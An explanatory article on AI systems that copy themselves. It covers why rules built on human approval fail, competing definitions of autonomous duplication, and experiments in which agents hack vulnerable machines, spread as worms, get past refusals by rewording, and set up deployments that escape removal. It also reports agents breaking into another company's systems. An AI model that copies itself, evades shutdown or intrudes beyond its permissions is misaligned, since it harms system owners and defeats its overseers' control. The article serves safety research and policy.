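# Ethical guidelines for AI development and their enforcement on systems that can copy themselves

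## Guidelines for AI and systems that can copy themselves

Ethical guidelines for artificial intelligence (AI) are published statements of how people ought to develop and use AI systems. Governments, companies, professional bodies and research groups write them, and breaking them is not in itself punishable by law. AI companies have since added policies on dangerous abilities in their models, and a few legislatures have begun to turn parts of these guidelines and policies into law.

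Nearly all of these rules address people and organisations, such as the developers who train a system and the businesses that use it. They are poorly suited to autonomous duplication, in which an AI system produces a working copy of itself without a person starting or approving that copy. Researchers often call this self-replication.

### Models, weights and agents

An AI model is a computer program that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Programmers train it on large amounts of data instead of writing out its behaviour line by line. Training adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, until the outputs are good enough. The weights determine how the model behaves, and anyone who has them can run the model on suitable hardware. Developing a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio,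 Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts. The finished weights, however, are files that a computer can copy like any others.

Model weights are large files. The models in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) include Qwen3.6-27B, which has about 27 billion weights and runs on a single data-centre chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. At two bytes per weight, a common format, it fills roughly 54 gigabytes. Bigger models need several chips. Size matters for detection as well as cost. Jamieson O'Reilly, an offensive cybersecurity specialist quoted in Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*, thinks that transferring 100 gigabytes to each newly hacked machine would be very conspicuous on a company network.

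Access to a model's weights depends on how the developer releases it. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model. Bengio and colleagues stress that such a release is irreversible, because hosting sites can take the files down but cannot delete copies people have already stored. With a closed model, the developer keeps the weights on servers it owns or rents, and customers send requests and receive answers over the internet. A closed model therefore cannot normally read its own weights, let alone move them, unless someone or something gets past the developer's security. Moving weights out of the place where their developer keeps them is called exfiltration. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case of weight theft as of December 2025.

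A model on its own only produces output. It becomes an agent when software called a harness connects it to tools, so that it can take a series of actions on a computer. The harness also supplies memory and instructions. Typically, the harness sends the model a task description and a list of available tools, and the model outputs a command, such as one to list the files in a folder. The harness runs the command, adds the result to the model's input and prompts the model for the next step. This repeats until the task is done or something stops it. Some harnesses hold each command until a person approves it, but an operator can turn this check off to let the agent work unattended.

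An agent that can run commands could copy itself the same way system administrators routinely install models on new machines. It would transfer the weights, install the program that runs them, add the harness and its instructions, and start the system. To do this, it needs permission to read its own weights, a second machine with enough memory, and legitimate or stolen access to that machine. A copy with its own weights can run without the developer's servers. An agent built on a closed model usually lacks the weights, so the most it can do is copy its harness, which keeps sending requests to the developer's servers until the developer cuts it off.

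### Four kinds of rule

Rules for AI differ in who writes them and in what happens to someone who ignores them.

Governments, standards bodies, professional associations and campaigners issue statements of principle, which rely on persuasion. One current example is the AI Risk Management Framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US federal agency that develops technical standards. A commentary in the National Law Review describes it as a voluntary document that calls on organisations to define who oversees an AI system and that lists the ability to shut a system down among practical approaches to safety. NIST advises organisations to safely stop developing a system that presents unacceptable risk, but an organisation does not break the law merely by ignoring this advice.

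A company safety framework is narrower and more technical. It sets out which model abilities the developer considers dangerous and what the company will do when a model has them. Many frameworks use capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which the company promises stronger safeguards. The company makes these promises before anyone knows which model will reach the thresholds. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published version 3.0 of its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2026. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated such frameworks in 2025. Each company writes its own policy, and the managers who apply it can also change it. Because the policy is public, outsiders can at least compare the company's conduct with it.

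Companies also make voluntary pledges jointly with governments. On 29 September 2026, the leaders of six companies, including Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump ("super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI). They committed to internal controls on their most advanced models, an internal team to check those controls, an outside auditor and oversight by a board committee. The controls are meant to keep models from hacking into other systems or otherwise gaining unintended access to them, which bears directly on copying. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the accord creates no new regulatory requirements, and Trump called it morally binding. A company that broke it would face real but hard-to-predict consequences, such as embarrassment and perhaps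 anger from the White House.

Laws, unlike statements of principle, are backed by a state that can hire staff to enforce them. The most often discussed example is California's SB 53. *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025), from the law firm Jenner & Block, calls it the first law in the United States to regulate developers of frontier models, meaning the most capable ones. The firm also reports that the state's attorney general planned to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists" to help enforce California's recent AI laws.

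Voluntary commitments can become legally binding. The signatories of the White House accord accept that it may make sense to "codify these steps into laws or regulations", according to the text quoted in IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*. A court can also give a voluntary promise legal weight without a new statute, by treating it as a public statement that turned out to be misleading. California makes an argument of this kind in a lawsuit against OpenAI. Still, Bengio and colleagues found in early 2026 that most efforts to manage the risks of advanced AI remained voluntary.

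### A system that deploys itself

Many rules of all four kinds depend on human approval. A "human in the loop" is a person who reviews and approves an action before the system carries it out. The commentary in the National Law Review recommends a similar check for companies, which could require documented approval before a model modifies itself or builds its successor. An obvious extension is to require approval before a system is deployed, or put into operational use.

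Suppose a company requires a named employee to approve in writing each new machine on which an AI system will run. With that approval, the company downloads an open-weight model, connects it to a harness and assigns the resulting agent to keep an online service running as traffic rises and falls. Some weeks later, during a surge in traffic, the agent finds a password in a configuration file, uses it to enter another business's server, copies its weights and harness there and starts a second instance of itself without anyone's instruction or approval. The assignment is realistic. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) tests agents for self-replication in a setting where they must balance changing workloads.

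It is unclear who has broken the rule. The employee approved the original installation and never received a request about another. The managers did not order the copy. The developer of the model published the weights long before and may never have heard of the company. The agent did what the rule forbids, but it has no money to pay a fine and no licence to lose. Rewording the rule so that the company answers for whatever its agents do would fix this part of it. The National Law Review commentary takes this approach, which it borrows from financial regulation. Broker-dealers, the firms that trade securities, must name the people who supervise their automated systems, and they cannot escape liability by blaming the software. A senior person at an AI company could answer for an agent in the same way. This seems sensible, though it helps only if somebody can connect the copy with the company.

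An auditor who checked the company's approval file would find nothing wrong, because it holds a correctly signed form for the only installation anybody requested. The evidence of the copy is elsewhere, such as in a login record, a spike in network traffic, or an unexplained electricity or cloud bill at the business whose server now runs it. Someone has to monitor these signs and recognise what they mean. The model's developer cannot help, because a copy with its own weights runs locally and sends no data to the developer.

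If somebody does notice, the company can switch off the original agent, but the copy will keep running. The senior person with authority to pause the system has no authority over another firm's server, and may not know which server it is. If there is only one copy, the other firm can solve the problem by finding it and wiping the machine. If the copy has made further copies, then, as Air and colleagues point out, stopping the system means disabling every one of them. A fine or court order against the company may come months later, and although it might make the company more careful next time, it won't stop copies that are already running. The extreme case is loss of control, where the people responsible for an AI system can no longer direct, correct or stop it.

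A rule is enforceable when someone can detect a breach, attribute it and impose a consequence in time to matter. The approval rule in this example is weak on all three counts, and stricter wording would only partly fix attribution and would not fix the other two. The rule is weak because it assumes that every deployment has to pass through a person who could refuse to sign, but the agent had a way to deploy without going through anyone. According to the National Law Review commentary, most current frameworks likewise assume a human who can observe, evaluate and intervene.

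The check could be built into the software. If the harness had held every command until a person approved it, the agent could not have started the transfer by itself. This would help a good deal, but it would also remove much of the reason for using an agent, since somebody would have to read the commands, and a tired reader may approve a file transfer that looks like routine maintenance. Checking only new machines and large transfers would take less attention. This would protect the company that installed the check, but it would not stop other people from running the same open-weight model without one.

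### Why the question is practical in 2026

AI systems that copy themselves are no longer purely hypothetical. According to Reuters' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres*, in 2026 Air and colleagues had models copy themselves between machines in laboratory tests, and Anthropic reported success in simplified tests of its own. Researchers set up these tests and made them easier than a well-defended network would be, so the results are evidence that models can copy themselves under favourable conditions, but they don't show how often copying would succeed elsewhere.

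Agents have also acted outside the environments developers meant to keep them in. In the most prominent case, OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its agents had broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. The following month, OpenAI wrote that capable agents without proper safeguards can "take dangerous actions that no human directed", as quoted in Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). In response to the break-in, a coalition of 15 states demanded an account from the company, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. California's attorney general sued OpenAI on 16 November.

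## What counts as autonomous duplication

An agent can break into another company's systems, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026, without leaving a copy of itself there, and it can copy itself without breaking into anything. A rule against duplication therefore needs to define duplication separately from intrusion, and precisely enough for an investigator to apply the definition to a particular event.

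Autonomous duplication requires a working copy that no person started or approved. An investigator therefore has to establish what the system copied, whether the copy runs and can copy itself again, and who, if anyone, decided to create it. It also helps to know whether the copy can obtain computing power and survive attempts to remove it, because that affects how dangerous it is, but a copy still counts if an administrator deletes it after an hour.

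### What the system copies

Air and colleagues consider a copy complete if it includes the weights, the harness and the prompt. The prompt contains the goal. Without it, the new machine could run the same model but would sit idle until someone gave it a task. For an agent that works for weeks, files containing its history or to-do list serve a similar purpose.

A system can duplicate itself even if it relies on outside resources, such as somebody else's server and electricity. In *Self-Replicating Language Models*, a study of whether such models could count as a form of life, Hintze (2026) points out that no known organism reproduces without outside materials, and that viruses also use their host's machinery.

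It is less clear whether an agent that also relies on somebody else's model counts as duplicating itself. *Personality self-replicators*, a 2026 post on the Alignment Forum, describes agents built with OpenClaw, an open-source harness. About 50 kilobytes of text files distinguish one of these agents from another. An agent can upload its files to a new server, install OpenClaw there and start a second instance, which also sends requests to a commercial model. In *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025) exclude this by requiring a running copy that has the same functions as the original and does not depend on it to survive. They mainly tested open-weight models, because an agent that uses a remote model depends on a server it has not copied.

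Leaving these agents out would exempt the systems that can copy themselves most easily. It seems better to count them and note that the model's provider can cut them off.

*Persona self-replication experiment*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes an odder case. A persona, or stable character, running on a specially trained version of OpenAI's GPT-4o directed its own replication onto ordinary GPT-4o and then onto a different model, Llama-3.3-70B. The character carried over, but Llama's abilities differ from GPT-4o's, so the Llama version would probably fail the requirement of equal function. A regulator worried about a harmful goal spreading from model to model might still want to count it as duplication.

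### Whether the copy works

*SOCK* (Raizada, Chavarria and colleagues, 2025), a set of tests for self-replication, has the lowest threshold. An agent reaches level 0 by copying its own code into the folder it is already working in. This is a sensible starting point for a scale of ability, but it is too broad for a prohibition because backup software routinely copies files. Pan and colleagues' requirement that the copy be running and able to accept instructions is more useful for a rule.

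The copy should also be able to copy itself again, since otherwise each event adds only one system. *Dalek* (2026), a design for software agents that can rebuild and reproduce themselves, includes this in its definition of self-reproduction, which also requires the offspring to match its parent's description. In one task from *RepliBench*, a benchmark from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), an agent has to deploy copies of itself across a network, and the testers check whether a copy can then do the same task.

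This requirement helps separate duplication from the use of sub-agents, which are extra instances that an agent starts to handle parts of a job. Sub-agents are usually much less independent than the term "self-replication" suggests, although *From Text to Life* (2024), a paper on language models and artificial life, treats them as an early form of it. Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, built agents that could delegate work to sub-agents and exchange messages with them, all through one harness. Stopping such a harness stops every instance in it. Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, distinguish reproduction from "mere scaling" by whether each new instance operates independently and can reproduce further. A sub-agent that installed itself on another machine and kept running after its parent stopped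 would count as reproduction.

### Computing power and persistence

Published definitions differ most over what a copy needs in order to survive. Kinniment and colleagues work at METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and they define a broader ability called autonomous replication and adaptation. A system has it to the extent that it can do all of the following without help:

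- make money, for example through freelance work or cybercrime
- turn money or other resources into more computing power
- install its weights and harness on new systems and improve itself
- recognise when a strategy is failing and try another

METR's definition is demanding. Pan and colleagues gave their systems access to a target machine, so a system could pass their test without earning or renting anything. Passing that test would not be enough to meet METR's definition.

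AISI defines autonomous replication as the ability to create copies that can replicate across the internet, and divides it into four domains. The system must obtain resources, such as money or computing power; exfiltrate its weights from a controlled environment; replicate onto new computers; and persist there without coming back under human control. One task in the resources domain is to get a fabricated identity document past the kind of check that banks use. AISI regards all four as necessary, but does not treat success on the separate tasks as proof that a model could complete the whole sequence.

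METR excludes exfiltration from its threshold so that the threshold would still be informative if someone had already leaked or stolen the weights, since the system would then not need to extract them. Open-weight models normally don't need to extract their weights either, because the weights are already public.

Raizada and colleagues use two scales, so that a system can score high on copying and low on survival.

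| Level | Replication | Persistence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Copies a file within its working folder | Stops when the parent process stops |
| 1 | Starts a new process on the same machine | Runs as a hidden process or background service |
| 2 | Copies itself to a neighbouring container or virtual machine | Relaunches on a schedule |
| 3 | Transfers itself to a remote machine | Integrates with the system and restarts automatically |
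| 4 | Spreads across a network | Hides in the kernel, the core of the operating system |
| 5 | Manages copies across many systems | Hides in the hardware or in the software that runs virtual machines |

The levels are more useful than the tests behind them, which go no higher than level 2 on either scale. Some tasks can also be passed by starting a new process that runs a harmless command instead of the agent, which is not replication in any ordinary sense. The tests leave out buying computing power, which Raizada and colleagues consider central to the higher levels of persistence.

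Qu and colleagues describe persistence as a race between copying and removal. A family of copies survives when

λ_spawn > λ_takedown

where λ_spawn is the rate at which new working copies start and λ_takedown is the rate at which defenders remove them. If the family gains three copies a week and loses two, it grows, even though no single copy lasts long. The same agent could therefore be persistent on a neglected network and short-lived on a well-monitored one. This is a good reason to keep persistence out of the definition of duplication. Otherwise an investigator would have to wait and see how well the defenders did before deciding whether anything had happened.

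### Self-improvement, theft and computer worms

In recursive self-improvement, an AI system builds a better system, which builds a better one in turn. Duplication does not require improvement. Hintze explains that exact copies of the weights cannot evolve, because evolution needs differences that offspring inherit. A model that trained its own offspring would introduce such differences, but each generation would need a training run. A system can also do both, for instance by copying its weights and then training the copy further. METR's definition includes both processes. A rule should probably treat them separately, because a system that never improves can still spread. They are harder to separate in OpenClaw agents, because *Personality self-replicators* predicts that the agents' text files will change as they spread, and that the versions best at spreading will become more common.

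When a person steals a model's weights and installs them, the person, not the model, has done the exfiltration and copying. An agent can also duplicate itself without exfiltrating anything. In some of Air and colleagues' tests, the agent found the weights publicly available on Hugging Face, a site that hosts models, and downloaded them to the target machine. A rule aimed only at weights leaving a company would not apply to that transfer.

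An ordinary computer worm is harder to exclude. A worm is a malicious program that spreads between computers by itself. Nobody approves each copy, and every copy can make more, so it meets every part of the definition except being an AI system. A worm that follows fixed code can use only the weaknesses its author programmed it to use, so fixing those weaknesses stops it, whereas an AI agent can look for another way in. Air and colleagues also distinguish both from an attack that other researchers demonstrated in 2024, in which a malicious prompt spread between AI applications. That attack copied text but not the models or harnesses.

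### Who starts a copy

"Without a person starting it" is the hardest part of the definition because every copy depends on earlier human actions, such as training the model, writing the harness, renting the first server and typing the first task. If any of these counts as starting the copy, no AI system will ever duplicate itself autonomously, and a ban on autonomous duplication would never apply.

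Duplication is easy to classify when someone directly orders it. In an example from *Personality self-replicators*, Alice tells her agent to copy itself to a cloud service and goes to bed. Overnight, the agent uses her account to rent a server and starts the second instance. This is instructed replication because Alice asked for the copy, even though the agent worked alone.

Copying is harder to classify when the agent has been given a broad goal. *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested agents that were told to keep the load on an online service at a healthy level. The instructions did not mention copying, but adding instances was an effective way to do this. The operator wanted the result and had supplied the tools, but had not asked for any particular copy. The most autonomous copies are those that serve no purpose anyone gave the agent, such as one it makes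 to avoid being replaced.

Published sources classify these cases differently. Zhang and colleagues define self-replication as happening "without human supervision". Alice's agent meets this definition because she was asleep when it copied itself, even though she had ordered the copy. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes models that copy themselves "without being explicitly prompted to do so", which excludes Alice's agent and includes the one managing the load. AISI tracks this behaviour with *RepliBench*, but the benchmark measures ability, and AISI acknowledges that a perfect score would not show that a model would try to replicate spontaneously. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) defines a "rogue deployment" as a set of agents running autonomously "without human knowledge or permission", regardless of who started them.

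Developers' descriptions are no more reliable. A pseudonymous developer, Sigil, describes the program automaton as self-replicating, with "No human operator required", although Sigil built it. Qu and colleagues call this pattern "launch-and-detach", in which a person deploys a system whose later operation no longer depends on what that person wants.

The most workable test applies to each copy separately. A person has started or approved a copy if they ordered it, or if they agreed in advance to a defined group of copies that includes it. The agreement must cover at least where the copies may run and how many there may be. If a manager allows up to ten instances on the company's own servers, an eleventh instance, or one on a customer's server, would fall outside that approval.

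This also helps with chains of copies. In one of Air and colleagues' experiments, the researchers prompted the first agent once, and each copy then launched the next. They had chosen every target machine beforehand, so all of the copies count as instructed replication. If a criminal released the same agent on the open internet with an order to spread, the criminal would have ordered the first copy but would not have chosen the hundredth or known where it was. It makes sense to count such later copies as autonomous, because nobody decided on them individually or set a limit that included them. That would not excuse the criminal, since a person can be responsible for copies they did not individually approve.

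### Hard cases

| Case | What is copied | Who starts it | Can the copy run and copy again? | Computing power and persistence | Autonomous duplication? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An automatic scaling service adds instances under load | Instances of a model or agent | The operator, through a fixed rule and limit | It runs, but the scaling service makes any further copies | The operator supplies the machines and can remove instances | No |
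| An agent told to keep a service running copies itself to do so | Its harness and instructions, and perhaps its weights | Nobody orders the copy, but the goal makes it useful | Yes, if it has the same tools and access | The operator's machines, or others the agent can reach | Yes, unless the operator approved those copies in advance |
| A model installs a different model | The other model's weights, with a harness and prompt | A person, or the installing agent | Often, but it copies the other model | Depends on the target machine | No, though the new system may later duplicate itself |
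| A user downloads open weights and lets an agent loose | Nothing at first, then whatever the agent copies | The user starts the first instance | Yes, if the agent can read or download its weights | The user's machine at first, then whatever the agent obtains | Not the first installation, but any later copy that nobody approved |

The first two cases can look identical from outside, since in both a second instance appears on a server when traffic rises. To tell them apart, Zhang and colleagues set the number of instances needed to fix the problem and count any beyond it as overuse. This is a reasonable measure of waste, but it does not show who approved the copies. An agent could stay within that number and still put a copy somewhere its operator had forbidden.

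In their second scenario, an automated process keeps shutting down instances to save resources, and the agent has to keep its service available. Creating a separate deployment that the shutdowns can't reach counts as completing the task. This scenario is the clearer case of autonomous duplication because the agent is working around a limit that the operator set. But the tests do not always match the researchers' definition, which requires the agent to copy its weights. The closed models in the study ran on their developers' servers, so the new instances could not have contained the models' weights.

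The third case occurred in Air and colleagues' tests. Claude and GPT models could not reach their own weights, so the researchers had them install an open-weight Qwen model on the target machine. Pan and colleagues explicitly exclude installing another model from self-replication, though it would count if the Qwen agent then copied itself unprompted. A ban on systems copying "themselves" would therefore not cover Claude or GPT installing Qwen, even though the defender of the hacked machine faces the same problem whether a model installs itself or another model.

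### What different wordings prohibit

A ban on copying without an explicit prompt would cover an agent that copies itself to keep a service running, but not one that a criminal has ordered to spread. Requiring approval for each copy would cover both, but it would also apply to routine scaling unless managers could approve copies in advance. A rule that covered only copying weights would exempt every OpenClaw agent that uses a commercial model.

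*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a proposal for a legal system for AI agents, uses the term "replicant" for both a copy of an agent and a sub-agent with a different function, without distinguishing copies by who started them. It prohibits replication unless each replicant is registered at the moment of its creation. Agents replicate too quickly for anyone to decide each case as it arises, so the proposal sets the conditions in advance. The rules could also make a company liable for unregistered replicants that its agents create.

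Under this rule, Alice's agent would have to register its copy even though she ordered it. A closed model that installed Qwen as a new agent would have to register that too, so the rule covers a case that the word "themselves" leaves out. The drawback is that a sub-agent created for a minute to look up a train time would also need an entry. But an investigator could check whether the copy was in the register instead of having to work out what a person meant by a broad instruction typed weeks earlier.

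## What tests show about AI models copying themselves

In most experiments on self-replication, researchers tell an agent to copy itself and see how far it gets. These tests of instructed replication measure ability. Far fewer studies have looked at propensity, meaning whether an agent would copy itself without being asked.

By late 2026 there was strong evidence that AI models could copy themselves. Several could break into a machine that researchers had left vulnerable and install a working copy there, and that copy could then do the same to another machine. There is less evidence about how likely models are to copy themselves, and most of it comes from tasks in which extra copies helped the agent do its job.

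### The first tests

A team at Fudan University in Shanghai reported in December 2024 that two open-weight models could copy themselves when instructed to. According to BGR's *AI can now replicate itself*, Meta's Llama-3.1-70B produced a separate working copy in five of ten trials, and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B did so in nine of ten.

In March 2025 Pan and colleagues extended their test to 32 models. They told each agent to copy itself but didn't say how. The agent had to find out what software the target machine lacked, install it, transfer the files, and start both the model and the harness. Eleven of the 32 models managed to copy themselves. Success rates rose with model size, from 10% at 14 billion weights to 70% at 123 billion.

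The result was surprising because OpenAI and Google DeepMind had found that their own models could complete only a few of the steps. Those models ranked well above the ones the Fudan team tested on public leaderboards, so the difference was probably in the tests. Pan and colleagues suspect that the harness made the difference. Theirs made the model list what it was missing and plan three steps ahead before each action. The developers had published too little about their own harnesses for anyone to repeat their tests. A low score may therefore mean only that the testers used a poor harness, which is a problem for any rule that relies on developers' own results.

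AISI's *RepliBench*, published in April 2025, instead scores the skills involved in self-copying separately, using 20 families of tasks. Air and colleagues report that, given ten attempts at a task, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a better than even chance of at least one success in 15 of the 20 families. This is a lenient measure, since an agent that succeeds on only 7% of attempts has a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten. Still, AISI's measure of these abilities rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025.

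### Breaking in before copying

Air and colleagues at Palisade Research tested the steps together. In more than 1,000 trials, they gave an agent the address of a server running a deliberately vulnerable website and told it to break in, find login details and install a complete copy of a model and its harness. A trial succeeded if the copy answered requests. Claude and GPT models cannot access their own weights, so they installed Qwen3.5-122B instead.

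| Model | Weights it copied | Trials | Refusals | Working copies | Success rate without refusals | Success rate in all trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Its own | 124 | 77 | 9 | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Its own | 26 | 1 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | Its own | 31 | 0 | 4 | 13% | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Its own | 59 | 11 | 16 | 33% | 27% |
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Qwen's | 36 | 0 | 2 | 6% | 6% |
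| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Qwen's | 43 | 6 | 6 | 16% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Qwen's | 40 | 4 | 29 | 81% | 72% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Qwen's | 50 | 3 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 (November 2025) | Qwen's | 127 | 42 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Qwen's | 82 | 46 | 12 | 33% | 15% |

The widely quoted success rates of 81% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 33% for GPT-5.4 leave out trials where the model refused. GPT-5.4 refused more than half the time, and its rate over all trials is 15%. The higher figure is more relevant to a determined criminal, because Air and colleagues found that refusals were inconsistent and rewording the request could get past them. Refusals still lower the success rate for an ordinary user who asks only once.

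The Claude models improved mostly at copying, not hacking. Claude Opus 4, the oldest Claude model tested, took full control of the target in all 36 of its trials but got a copy working in only two. Nine months later, Claude Opus 4.6 took control in 35 of the 36 trials it did not refuse and got 29 copies working. The break-in was evidently easy, and installing a large model on an unfamiliar machine was harder.

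Air and colleagues then tested whether the copies could copy themselves again. They saved the state of a successful copy of Qwen3.5-122B, started new trials from it against a second machine, and repeated this for a third. Excluding refusals, the success rate was 9% on the second machine and 6% on the third. At these rates, if an agent had only one attempt at each machine, about one chain in a thousand would complete all three copies.

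The researchers also ran one chain from start to finish without saved states. They rented machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India, and started Qwen3.6-27B on the Canadian one with a single prompt. The agent broke into the American machine, installed its weights and harness, passed on the prompt and started the copy. That copy did the same on the Finnish machine, and the Finnish copy did the same on the Indian one. Each target had a different weakness, and the chain took 2 hours 41 minutes without human help. The researchers stopped it there, although the last copy was ready to continue. A single run can't establish a success rate, but it shows that a model small enough to run on one data-centre chip can complete a chain over the open internet when suitable machines are available.

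### A worm on a simulated company network

In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026), Guan, Blanchard and colleagues from the University of Toronto, the Vector Institute, the University of Cambridge and ServiceNow tested what happens when copies can keep trying to spread. They built an AI worm around an unmodified open-weight model that runs on one chip, then released it on an isolated network of 33 virtual machines that imitated a company's servers, workstations and smart devices. They gave the worm the objective of spreading to as many machines as possible, but no information about the network's layout or weaknesses.

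The researchers ran the experiment 15 times, for seven days each. On average, the worm took control of 23.1 machines and copied itself to 20.4 of them. The copies made further copies for about five generations, and for seven generations in two of the runs.

Individual attacks often failed, usually because the model made a mistake in the attack code, and only 44% of attempts gained full control of a machine. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, puts the success rate of a complete attack at about 37%. He considers this high enough to worry about but low enough to make the worm a useful test for future open-weight models (Clark 2026, *Import AI 467*). A failed attempt did little to hold the worm back, because another copy on the network could try the same machine later with a different approach. A low success rate per attempt, such as those on Palisade's second and third machines, is therefore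 a poor guide to how far a persistent group of agents would get.

The number of copies rose at a roughly steady rate, then levelled off as only the difficult machines remained. These runs give no evidence of exponential growth, but a network of 33 machines is too small to show how a worm would spread on the internet.

The model succeeded partly because of the researchers' engineering. It kept making errors when it tried to install its own software, so Guan and colleagues gave it ready-made tools that packaged the code and launched a copy. With these tools, it copied itself to 88% of the machines it controlled. The model still had to deal with missing software and blocked permissions, which no fixed installer could do on every machine.

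Guan and colleagues call the threat self-sustaining because the worm can run its model on chips it has taken over. Infected machines without a suitable chip send their requests to infected machines that have one. In the seven-day runs, however, every copy used a model running on the researchers' own chips, so those runs did not test whether the worm could supply its own computing power. The researchers tested this separately on machines with real chips attached, where the worm installed the model and launched a working copy in 22 of 32 attempts. Both parts of the process work, but nobody has yet tested them together in a week-long run.

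The worm also rewrote its own code on several occasions without being asked to by its designers, either after a failed attempt or to get around a local security control. The researchers therefore stopped relying on its logs and checked each machine directly, and an investigator outside a laboratory would have to be at least as careful.

### Small models on cheap devices

Few machines on the internet have data-centre chips, which limits how far a worm that needs them can spread. On 12 October 2026, Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which investigates dangerous abilities in AI models, reported on whether models could spread through household devices instead. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers* describes the main tests.

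In one test, Qwen3.5-9B, a small open-weight model, had to get a model running on unfamiliar hardware, and it succeeded on eight of nine types of machine. In another test, the team ran a 26-billion-weight model across 15 linked Android TV boxes, which cost about $55 each. The model produced 0.39 tokens (short words or parts of longer ones) per second, so 300 words would take about a quarter of an hour.

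A third test examined whether a model could spread to other devices. The team set up eight simulated Android devices and deliberately left a control connection open on each. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model with 744 billion weights, reached all eight devices in four of five trials and seven in the other. It ran on a separate server and installed Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, on each device. It did not copy itself because its own weights take up more than a terabyte.

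No other open-weight model in the tests completed the sequence without GLM-5.2 coordinating it. The smaller models could ask a larger one for help but did not use this option effectively. According to Reuters, models stronger than GLM-5.2 also succeeded in these simplified tests.

The results show that the models that can manage the whole process do not fit on cheap devices. Anthropic projects that a model of about 30 billion weights could be capable enough to do so by the end of 2026. The projection extrapolates from past growth on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a measure of general ability, and assumes that skill at copying will keep pace. Palisade's results suggest that this skill can jump suddenly. GPT-5.1 produced no working copies in 85 trials that it did not refuse, but GPT-5.4, released four months later, produced 12 in 36. The projected date could therefore be too early or too late.

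A capable small model would still be slow. Anthropic estimates that at the speed of the TV boxes, Qwen3.5-9B would need 28 to 51 hours to set up a model on one new host. Even two million hijacked devices, roughly the Kimwolf botnet's peak size, would together provide only about as much computing power as 40 Nvidia H100 chips. Tom's Hardware finds this unimpressive, and it is unimpressive for running a large AI operation, but an agent would need much less just to stay in existence.

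### Copying that nobody requested

In every test described so far, someone ordered the model to copy itself or spread. Zhang and colleagues gave no such order to their agents, which had to keep an online service running. The agents ran on a cluster, a group of machines that share work, and could add instances of themselves with a routine command. Zhang and colleagues tested 18 models, three of them both with and without step-by-step reasoning, for a total of 21 configurations. Each configuration had ten trials in each of two scenarios.

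The agents faced heavy load in one scenario and the steady removal of instances in the other. In each scenario, 18 of the 21 configurations created at least one new instance.

Copying was the right response here, so it is not alarming in itself. The busy service needed three instances to recover, and an agent that added none had failed. The overuse rate, or how often an agent exceeded the number required, is more informative than whether it copied at all.

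| Model | Trials with too many copies, heavy load | Trials with too many copies, threat of removal |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| o4-mini | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| GPT-4o | 1 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without extended reasoning | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
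| Llama-3.1-70B | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

Whether a model made too many copies of itself depended as much on the scenario as on the model. Claude Sonnet 4 added exactly two instances in every trial under heavy load, but created too many in nine of ten trials when something was removing its instances. Qwen2.5-72B showed the opposite pattern, so a developer who tested only one scenario could have judged either model safe, depending on the scenario.

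A low overuse rate can include one very bad run. GPT-4o made too many copies in only one of ten trials under heavy load, but it created 38 copies across the ten. The other nine trials can account for at most 18, so that one trial must have produced at least 20. For the cluster's owner, one such incident could be worse than many runs that each add one instance too many.

Zhang and colleagues' tables support a weaker claim than their conclusion that more than half of the agents showed a "pronounced tendency toward uncontrolled self-replication". Under heavy load, 14 of the 21 configurations made too many copies at least once, but only seven did so in half or more of their trials. Under threat of removal, the corresponding numbers are 11 and eight.

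Seven configurations also set up, at least once, a separate deployment that the removals could not reach. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did this most often, in seven of ten trials. Zhang and colleagues describe this as an escape and attribute it to survival pressure. A plainer explanation is that the agent could have been pursuing its assignment with no concern for its own survival. According to its instructions, its main mission was to keep the service continuously available despite the reductions, and a separate deployment did that. The result for the operator is the same either way, but better instructions might fix the behaviour if the agent was pursuing its assignment, and probably would not if it was trying to survive.

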